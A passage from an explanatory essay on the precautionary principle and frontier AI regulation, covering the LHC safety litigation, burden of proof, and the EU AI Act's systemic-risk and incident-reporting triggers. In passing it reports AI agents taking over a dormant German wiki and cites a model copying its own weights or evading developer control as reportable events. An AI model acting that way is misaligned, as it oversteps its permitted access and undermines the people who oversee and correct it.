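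They therefore looked for evidence in the sky. Cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, so if such collisions could make dangerous black holes, they would have done so already. The Earth's survival doesn't prove the collider safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through. In the collider, the momentum of two protons meeting nearly head-on largely cancels out, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop the fast black holes and found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the collider could make black holes that would quickly destroy the Earth, those eight stars should have disappeared long ago.

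### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The court dismissed the case that year for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the case failed again two years later. The court repeated that the United States government did not control the collider, and added that the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm". Suing CERN itself would have been difficult because it has legal immunity in Switzerland and France.

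A German woman who lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, went to the German courts. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted the courts to make its government press for limiting the collider's energy to the level older machines had already used, at least until experiments had refuted the warnings. The lower courts turned her down, and in February 2010 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint.

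The court did accept that she could bring her case before the main proceedings had finished. The collider would reach the disputed energy before any final judgment, and if she was right, she would then lose her rights for good. Irreversibility therefore helped her get the court to consider her case, but it did not make up for weaknesses in her evidence.

The court then described the state's duties in terms that seemed to favour her. The greater the potential harm to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. When the harm would be catastrophic, a comprehensible possibility is enough if scientists are discussing it or cannot completely rule it out. The state must then take suitable precautions, or stop taking part if it is involved in the activity. Physicists had discussed dangerous black holes, and Germany was taking part in the experiment.

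She lost because the court first required her to show that there was a danger at all. For a warning based on theoretical physics, its requirements came to this:

1. The complainant must present a coherent case, and cannot simply repeat other people's warnings and demand that the state refute them.
2. She must deal with the counterarguments at an adequate scientific level. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough.
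3. Her supporting assumptions must not contradict the established knowledge of the field.
4. The chain of causes she describes must be open to independent checking.

Her complaint fell short on several of these. She attacked a theorem that the collider's safety did not depend on. This was presumably Hawking's theorem, since the argument from white dwarfs assumes that it fails. She also relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she herself said nobody had published or even outlined. According to a news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not coherently explain what would cause the disaster.

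The court set these requirements mainly for a practical reason. If an unrefuted warning were enough, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster it might cause, and officials could not tell serious warnings from unfounded ones. Under the Wingspread statement's burden of proof, by contrast, CERN would have had to prove the experiment safe before starting it.

The court also refused to treat the size of the alleged harm as a reason to relax the requirements, and it distinguished the nuclear cases on this point. In those cases, everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it, whereas the collider dispute was about whether the danger existed.

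The German woman's main proceedings ended in 2012, when the higher administrative court in Münster found no objective evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

### Which experts a judge can trust

The German courts relied on the government's assessment, which followed the prevailing view among physicists. Johnson explains that a judge might hesitate to rely on that view because every potential expert witness has a personal stake in the outcome, either a career in physics or a fear of falling into a black hole. By CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. All five members of its 2008 safety group came from its theory division. Physicists also remembered that the United States Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion. The cancellation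 ended many careers, and some of the project's supporters blamed it partly on disunity among physicists.

Johnson also shows how the conclusions grew stronger as they passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The safety group, which relied on their paper, found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's work as "excluding any possibility" of danger. A judge who read only the committee's statement would not have learned that the argument rested on eight stars.

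Johnson is suspicious of CERN for repeatedly replacing its arguments after presenting each one with complete confidence. That confidence deserves suspicion, but scientists should replace an argument when someone finds a hole in it, and the 2008 argument had to withstand objections that nobody had raised in 1999.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised two more objections. He argued that, on another model, black holes could grow quickly on Earth without destroying white dwarfs. He also argued that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for the black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within 19 days but had not answered the second by the time Johnson wrote. Plaga suggested that CERN increase the collider's energy in small steps, and did not ask it to abandon the project.

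His second objection would have been a better test of the German requirements than the complaint the court received. In it, he addressed the best safety argument and named the assumption he disputed. A complaint built on this objection might have met the court's requirements for a warning and still failed, because the court let the government choose between scientific opinions as long as it considered every tenable one.

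Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion, looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias. Judges are better equipped for some of this than for evaluating particle physics. For example, they can ask who chose the members of a safety panel or whether anyone has replied to a published objection.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

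A judge who trusts the experts completely still has to allow for honest mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

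*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 0.001 | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |

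The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second row. With the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

The chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Predictions based on well-understood physics can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

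The safety case for the Long Island collider also had a flaw. One fear was that the machine might create a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planets were constantly being destroyed, anyone considering the question would live on one that had survived. Correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

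When a report's estimate of the danger is moderate, a hidden flaw could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller, as some critics object. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. A second argument that independently reaches the same conclusion reduces the doubt, although other critics object that it never goes away because every argument might be flawed. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, both fail only one time in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion.

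Giddings and Mangano's paper combined several arguments of this kind. They argued that black holes should evaporate, and that a stable one would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth. If both arguments failed, they said, damage to stars would be visible. Ord and colleagues thought the combination was much stronger than any single argument, but still not enough. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming it was that low.

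In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson makes a similar point about a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Such an estimate is of little use to a court because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. Anyone could ignore the danger if the estimate were right.

For a court, the formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a big enough disaster warrants attention even at a low probability, considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer a version of this with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that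 dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for the collider, because critics had described how running it could destroy the Earth, but nobody had described how leaving it off could.

Still, a claimant who argues only that CERN's physicists may have made a mistake would be asking a German court to act on residual risk. The formula is more useful as a reason to check the safety argument before the machine starts. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red" team look for a danger while a "blue" team assesses the risk objectively, and that each team then criticise the other. This would fit the Constitutional Court's rule that the state must exhaust its sources of knowledge before it accepts a risk that nobody can remove.

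### When theory has been enough

Courts have accepted theory most readily when the hazard was already known and theory was needed only to show how it could reach people or animals. The fuel at the Kalkar reactor was known to be lethal, so an accident known only from calculations was enough to require precautions, though the reactor could still get its licence. Similarly, neonicotinoids were already known to be toxic to bees, and the restriction on spraying them relied on theory only to show how bees would be exposed.

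Courts have rejected theoretical arguments when theory had to establish that the hazard existed and most experts disagreed. In this respect, the "purely hypothetical" risk of EU law resembles the German idea of residual risk. But the German order would not exclude every hazard known only from theory. If specialists had worked out a credible mechanism and other specialists could not rule it out, the state's duties as the court described them would call for precautions. A theoretical argument that advanced AI might escape human control would have to meet the same requirements.

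The German court set a lower standard for theories that predict safety than for theories that predict harm. It let the government rely on established knowledge, while acknowledging that such knowledge is always open to correction, but required the woman from Zurich to supply a causal chain that others could test. This difference makes sense in a field with a long record of successful predictions, such as particle physics. It is less justified in a young field, where the theory that predicts safety may be as untested as the one that predicts harm.

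The result also depended on who was asking for precaution. Private citizens wanted judges to overrule governments that saw no danger, and the courts' deference to the executive hurt their case. If the German government had itself wanted to limit the collider's energy, that deference would have favoured caution. Opponents of the limit could have invoked the constitutional freedom of research, but they would have had to persuade a court to choose between rival physicists, which the Constitutional Court refused to do in 2010.

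## What the law requires once the trigger is met

Once a threat meets the trigger, a precautionary rule may either permit or require a government to act, which affects who can use the rule in court. A permission helps a government defend a product restriction against the manufacturer, while a duty helps people like the woman from Zurich, who wanted judges to make a reluctant government act.

### Permission and duty

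The international lawyer James Crawford describes a reading of precaution that permits regulation while the evidence about a risk is unclear. Druzin and colleagues call this the weaker interpretation and see its main use in trade disputes. In a 2001 ruling on asbestos, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy does not automatically have to follow the majority of scientists. But in *Hormones* it held that precaution does not by itself release judges from reading a treaty in the normal way, so a government still has to show that the treaty's text allows its measure.

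EU courts have described precaution as a duty. In *Artegodan*, the court described the principle as "requiring" authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice expected action as soon as there was "serious scientific information" about the potential health risks of a relatively new product. In both cases, though, a company was challenging a restriction, so neither court had to order an unwilling authority to act.

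International judges have given the duty more content by making precaution part of due diligence. In the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), precaution is one of several "guiding principles" for applying other rules. The judges agreed with the seabed chamber that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks. They also described what a diligent state does:

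- It passes laws that cover private operators as well as public ones, and it enforces them.
- It actively looks for the scientific information it needs to judge how probable and how serious the harm is.
- It assesses the risks of planned activities, and sometimes notifies and consults other states.
- It uses readily available technology that would reduce the risk, although the cost may limit what others can expect of it.

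The judges expect more of rich states than of poor ones. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. That duty would matter for frontier AI because private companies build most of the models. If a court extended the duty beyond the environment, a government could not defend itself by saying that companies created the risk. Foster also notes that the opinion is not binding, although such opinions often clarify binding law.

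The care that due diligence requires rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. For climate change, both are high. When experts dispute whether a threat exists at all, the potential harm may be serious enough to require great care, but its doubtful probability reduces the care required. Due diligence therefore most clearly supports measures that reduce the uncertainty, such as research and risk assessment. It gives much less guidance on whether a state must stop an activity.

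### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Because studies of the tin coating conflict, the company can probably sell it if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but probably not if the company has to prove it safe.

The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the company from the start. In *Telstra*, Preston held that the burden shifts only once both conditions of the trigger are met. Bateman and Cashmere explain that the decision-maker must then assume the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. This shift affects only the question of damage, which is one consideration among several and does not override the others. The coating company might therefore fail to rebut the two rat studies and still win approval, for example because the coating prevents many cases of food poisoning.

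In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the dispute arose after Uruguay authorised two pulp mills, one of which was built, on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in a 1975 treaty on the river reversed the burden, and Uruguay strongly disagreed. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but not that it therefore operated as "a reversal of the burden of proof".

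States can still agree in a treaty to reverse the burden of proof. Under the 1992 OSPAR convention, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. Without such a clause, a reversal has much less support. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, treats reversal as one interpretation of the precautionary principle, whose precise meaning remains uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that reversal lacks sufficient international support.

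Druzin and colleagues nevertheless favour reversing the burden of proof for AI. They borrow an argument from Judge Weeramantry, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to revive its case against French nuclear tests. He pointed out that the party creating a threat may hold most of the information about it. This is a good reason to make AI developers test their models and disclose the results, but a weaker reason to make them prove safety, because they may not know how their models will behave either.

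Much also depends on what the developer has to prove. Druzin and colleagues want AI products kept off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Probably no developer could meet that standard because, as the court said in *Pfizer*, scientists can never prove that a product carries no risk. Under Preston's approach, a developer would have to show that a particular threat is negligible, for instance that a model gives a novice no real help in growing a dangerous virus. Developers can at least partly test whether that is true.

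Drug approval shows that a burden on the developer can work. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, describes how American companies must test a new drug in laboratories and on people under supervision before they may sell it. Monitoring continues after approval because trials cannot reveal every effect. AEI doubts that risk rules built on precaution suit large language models, and would rather regulate specific applications. Drug approval is hard to copy partly because a drug has a stated use to test for, while a general-purpose model has countless uses. But AEI's alternative also has a gap, since rules for medical or financial applications would not cover someone who used a general chatbot to plan an attack.

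### Choosing a measure

A precautionary measure usually has to be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its aim requires. Preston wanted the measure to match the threat and err on the side of protecting the environment, but not to try to avoid every risk. Suppose studies suggest that a mine must stay somewhere between 100 and 300 metres from a wetland to do no harm. Under this approach, the decision-maker would choose a distance close to 300 metres, but would not refuse the mine if that distance were enough.

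Uncertainty can make a strict measure easier to defend. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice saw no evidence that Swedish legislation against the solvent trichloroethylene went further than necessary. Researchers had found it difficult to establish the level of exposure at which the solvent becomes a serious health risk. If they had established a safe level, the company challenging the legislation could have argued that a limit at that level would protect people just as well.

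Rio also requires measures to be cost-effective. Suppose the regulator wants to cut children's exposure to the tin coating by 95%. A ban would cost $50 million, and a process that binds the chemical more tightly would cost $10 million. If both achieve the aim, the binding process is the cost-effective choice. The regulator can make this comparison without knowing how likely the coating is to be harmful.

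A cost-benefit analysis also has to establish whether the $10 million is worth spending. Suppose the coating would do $1 billion of damage if it were harmful, and that cutting exposure by 95% would prevent 95% of that damage.

*Expected benefit = probability that the coating is harmful × $950 million*

The binding process is worth its cost if that probability is above 1 in 95, or about 1.05%. If the studies cannot distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 5%, the cost-benefit analysis cannot determine whether the process is worth its cost, but the comparison of costs still gives a result.

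### Provisional and stepwise measures

Because precautionary measures rest on incomplete evidence, the law often makes them provisional, as with the EU's interim ban on virginiamycin. But if nobody is doing the research needed to review a provisional ban, it could easily last as long as a permanent one.

An international court can also order provisional measures, which may be mild, while a case is pending. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to act against a British nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks and devise ways to deal with them. Druzin and colleagues trace the phrase to the tribunal's 1999 order in *Southern Bluefin Tuna*, a case that New Zealand and Australia brought against Japan.

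A government can also allow an activity in steps and monitor the effects, an approach called adaptive management. New Zealand's courts considered this after a company applied to open nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of coastal inlets. A board of inquiry was concerned about water quality but approved some of the farms, on condition that the company used adaptive management. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Case Note for Advisory Panel*, a campaign group called Sustain Our Sounds objected that adaptive management was not available because there was too little baseline data. In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Ltd* (2014), the group lost its appeal over three farms.

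The group has identified a real weakness in stepwise permission. If nobody measures the water before a farm opens, later measurements cannot easily show what the farm has changed. The same problem would arise if a developer released an AI model in stages, first to a few hundred users and then to everyone. To tell whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks, testers need to know what similar people can do without it. The developer must also be able to reverse each step, which rules out publishing the model's weights as an early step.

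### The paralysis objection

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he calls the principle paralysing because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A rule against anything that might cause harm would forbid a genetically modified crop that might damage an ecosystem. It would also forbid banning the crop, because a ban might leave people hungry.

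ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. Such cases make Sunstein's objection harder to answer than Manson's, which concerned merely conceivable catastrophes. A minimum standard of evidence excludes those, but there may be good evidence that both the crop and the ban would cause serious harm.

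The Rio wording avoids the contradiction because it forbids neither course. A government that faces serious threats from both courses may choose either, as long as it does not use scientific uncertainty as its reason for delay, but the wording offers little guidance on which to choose. Preston's approach also avoids paralysis, because he treats environmental damage as one consideration among others.

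The Wingspread statement is more open to the charge of contradiction because it calls for precaution against any threat of harm from an activity. Its defenders could reply that a ban is not an "activity", so only the person who wants to sell the crop bears the burden of proof. That removes the contradiction, but only by giving the harm from bans less attention than the harm from crops.

Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, he supports a large margin of safety and would let regulators act on weaker evidence, but he would still have them choose the least costly way to achieve their aim.

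This principle could run into the same difficulty if both courses might end in catastrophe. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encourages states to use AI against disease outbreaks, so someone might argue that slowing AI down could deprive the world of its best defence against the next pandemic. Regulators would have to compare the evidence for that claim with the evidence that AI could help someone start a pandemic. Looking for the measure that sacrifices the fewest benefits may remove some of the conflict, because a government can restrict the most capable general-purpose models and leave specialised tools for vaccine research alone.

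### Certain benefits and speculative harms

Critics of precaution for AI argue that governments would give up assured benefits to prevent speculative harms. The legal scholar John McGinnis sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI now to address existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In the passages that Druzin and colleagues quote, he argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that the risks exist. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more.

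Writing for the think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue more broadly for an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology and deal with specific problems if they occur. They group the policies they oppose into bans, requirements for prior approval, and strict rules on use. Their examples include a proposal to ban self-driving cars in New York for 50 years to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and San Francisco's permits for delivery robots, which lasted 180 days and cost over $1,400 per robot.

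Their criticism has less force against Rio than against Wingspread. They define precaution as requiring a technology's proponent to prove it harmless, which Rio does not require. Many of their examples involve lost jobs or invasions of privacy, which would not meet a trigger limited to serious or irreversible damage to the environment or health. They also wrote in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and mostly discussed products unlike today's frontier models.

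ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic. It also accepts regulation where the potential harm is "more than minor" and other forces, such as markets and existing law, are unlikely to manage it. That is a lower threshold of harm than Rio's, so the main disagreement is about evidence. ITIF dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity as "nonsense", so it saw no reason to treat AI like nuclear power. Someone who accepted ITIF's principle but found those fears credible could support precaution for AI.

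Druzin and colleagues reply that precautionary law requires cost-effectiveness, not cost-benefit analysis. They are right about the Rio text. A government may require a safety test without first showing that the test's expected benefits exceed its cost. They add that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, supports precaution against catastrophes of unknown probability.

Their reply does not settle how much safety to aim for. In the tin coating example, the binding process was the cost-effective choice because the regulator wanted to cut exposure by 95%. If the regulator had wanted to eliminate exposure, the ban would have been cost-effective even at five times the price, because nothing else would have achieved that. Likewise, an indefinite halt to AI development might be the most cost-effective way to eliminate every risk from future models. Somebody still has to decide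 whether eliminating every risk is worth what people would lose, and that requires some weighing of costs and benefits, even if nobody can put numbers on them.

EU law requires some weighing of benefits and costs, since the treaty makes both relevant. The court in *Artegodan* gave the protection of health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests, but not all the benefits of AI are economic. For example, a model that helped doctors diagnose cancer would also protect health.

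McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and speculative harms also depends on the regulatory measure. A ban on existing models would take away benefits that people already enjoy, but a pause in developing more capable ones would mainly delay benefits that are still forecasts, just as the harms are. Given option value, his advice to wait for better knowledge is a good reason to delay regulation only if the damage can still be prevented or undone when that knowledge arrives.

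Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that regulation need not come at the expense of innovation, because well-designed rules give companies legal certainty and win consumers' trust. They favour rules that come early enough to prevent harm but can still be changed. Their argument is plausible for testing and transparency, since customers may prefer a product that someone has checked. It is much less persuasive for a pause, because customers would have no new product to trust.

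### From testing duties to a pause

The table assumes that a threat from frontier AI has met the trigger and that the standard applies to AI at all.

| Standard | Effect | Measures it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Rio wording | Uncertainty does not excuse delay | Any cost-effective measure, though it requires none in particular |
| Due diligence in the climate opinion | The state must take all reasonable steps | Public research, duties on developers to test and report, and consultation with other states |
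| *Telstra* | The developer must show that the threat is negligible, and the measure must be proportionate | Testing before release, release in stages, or refusal if nothing less would work |
| EU case law | Authorities may restrict a product on adequate scientific evidence | All of the *Telstra* measures, and suspension of a model already on the market |
| Wingspread statement | The proponent has the burden of proof | Approval before release, and a pause until developers prove their models safe |
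| Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle | A large margin of safety at the lowest cost | Strict limits on the most capable models, including a pause if cheaper safeguards would fail |

A duty to test is the easiest measure to justify. It is far less burdensome than a ban and produces some of the missing evidence, so even a government that doubts the threat has a reason to support it. Requiring approval before release is harder to justify, because a wrong refusal keeps a useful model from the public. The government would need to specify which threats the developer must address and what results are good enough.

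A pause would need the most justification. Outside the Wingspread approach, its supporters would have to show that testing, security measures and staged release could not achieve the same aim. They would also have to say which models it covers. If the danger arises only when people use a model, a pause on release may be enough, but if a model could escape control or be stolen during development, the pause may have to cover training too. A temporary pause is easier to defend if researchers will use the time to answer a particular question, such as whether a new safeguard works.

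A pause in one country might also fail to reduce the threat. If developers elsewhere carried on, the country would lose the benefits of its own models and might still be harmed by foreign ones. A court could then find the pause disproportionate because it would not achieve its aim. The best answer for supporters of a pause would be an international agreement, but even on climate change, the International Court of Justice required only good-faith efforts towards collective action, not the conclusion of treaties. If the same duty applied to AI, a government could meet it by negotiating seriously about a pause, even if the talks failed.

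## Severity and irreversibility triggers in AI rules

Several AI rules already have triggers, so a government does not always have to borrow one from environmental law. Some triggers apply when a developer or regulator foresees harm, as the Rio Declaration's does. Others apply only after harm has happened, so they work more like accident reporting than precaution. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" is a trigger of the first kind and "serious incident" is one of the second.

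### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Both definitions appear in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and users that depend on a model.

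The definition does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. "Significant" describes the impact on the market, which is a poor measure of how severe an epidemic is, even though an epidemic would disrupt trade. The list of protected interests is much wider than the Rio Declaration's. It includes public security and society as a whole, which easily cover the AI-assisted attack on bank accounts that was hard to fit under the EU's precautionary principle.

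The definition's link to the most advanced capabilities has no counterpart in Rio. Suppose a model released in 2026 could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and far more capable models are on sale by 2028. The older model would be as dangerous as before but would no longer match the most advanced ones. Read literally, the definition might stop covering the older model's risk, although it would presumably cover the same risk from the newer models.

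The knowledge condition requires only that the effects be reasonably foreseeable. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm but, like the climate opinion, gives no formula for combining the two.

### Precaution in the Code of Practice

Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In one of the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that the precautionary principle has an important role, particularly for systemic risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data" does not yet allow a complete assessment. When they identify risks, signatories should therefore extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is advancing.

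The recital has no damage condition of its own because it relies on the definition of systemic risk. It also covers only what a developer should count as evidence when listing risks, while other parts of the Code govern the decision about release. For example, if each new model has done much better than the last on a test of laboratory skills, the developer should consider what the next one could do, even if no existing model is dangerous.

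Such an extrapolation would probably count as more than the "mere conjecture" the court ruled out in *Pfizer*, because it starts from measurements. But those measurements only show what models can do, and someone would still have to explain how that ability leads to people being injured.

An appendix to the Code lists six traits that contribute to making a risk systemic, including being "Difficult or impossible to reverse". This trait covers permanent changes and lasting ones that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". It uses the looser sense of irreversible, close to Preston's consideration of time, difficulty and expense in *Telstra*. A separate trait covers harm that happens too fast for safeguards to keep up.

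None of the six traits is essential, so a risk can be systemic even if the damage would be easy to undo. The traits also matter less for the four risks that Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

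The duty to assess these four risks applies even if nobody has shown that the harm would be irreversible. Irreversibility could matter more for a risk outside the list, such as environmental damage or a concentration of power.

The Code requires a stronger response than Rio does. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if the signatory has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must take steps such as withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after the tests, and people may get around the safeguards.

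The developer then has to justify its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This looks like the Wingspread burden of proof, but the developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. A company with lenient criteria could easily meet that burden unless the AI Office objected to the criteria.

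### Serious incidents

A serious incident under the AI Act is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants.

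Irreversibility appears only in the outcome for infrastructure, where disruption must be both serious and irreversible, whereas Rio covers damage that is either. Suppose an AI system's error blacks out a region for three days, after which the operators restart the grid. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so it does not meet this part of the definition. If a patient dies because a hospital loses power, the incident is reportable as a death. But if nobody is badly hurt and nothing of value is damaged, the developer may not have to report the blackout.

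The wording matches the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes. The Act did not adopt the OECD's separate category of "AI hazard", which covers events that are only potentially harmful.

The European Commission wrote the draft for high-risk systems and explicitly left out general-purpose models. Both reporting duties use the same definition, however, so the draft is still a useful guide to what "irreversible" might mean for frontier AI. The Commission announced a consultation on it in September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The draft lists several things to consider when deciding whether a disruption is irreversible:

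- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- Water, soil or air is contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them.
- A rail junction, power substation or similar site is out of action and would take years to repair or replace.
- A satellite is lost and would take years to replace.

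Engineers can rebuild a substation, so the draft does not require damage to be physically impossible to repair. If the blackout had also destroyed large transformers that take years to replace, it would probably count as irreversible. The item on contamination is looser than the others because it has no minimum duration, so on its face it could include smoke that clears within a day.

The draft sets a fairly low bar for "serious". It gives disruption of social and economic activities as an example, which most blackouts cause. For health, a temporary impairment or a hospital stay can be enough. The irreversibility requirement therefore excludes more infrastructure failures than the seriousness requirement does.

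A provider must report an irreversible disruption within two days, when engineers may still be inspecting the damage. Under the draft, a provider that does not yet know whether the disruption is irreversible should still submit an initial report within that time. Much as in the Rio Declaration, uncertainty does not justify delay, but the reporting duty applies only after a disruption has happened.

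The Code of Practice has a similar timetable for general-purpose models. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory has two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines also apply if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, which might not cause any of the Act's four outcomes.

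### The wiki report

In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event does not obviously meet the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account reported a breach of fundamental rights obligations or serious harm to property. The Commission did not disclose which provision OpenAI had filed under or when it received the report.

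Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report even if the law did not require it. OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI may also have treated the takeover as a cybersecurity breach under the Code. Either way, the episode shows a weakness in triggers based on past harm. Agents taking over someone else's website may be a sign that more serious incidents will follow, but the Act's definition depends on the damage done in this incident.

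The Code partly fills this gap with the idea of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis counts three places where near misses matter, all about identifying or reassessing risks. The Code also mentions them in a fourth place, which requires a signatory reporting a serious incident to include any connected patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. But a near miss does not by itself trigger a reporting deadline.

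### Thresholds in American state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

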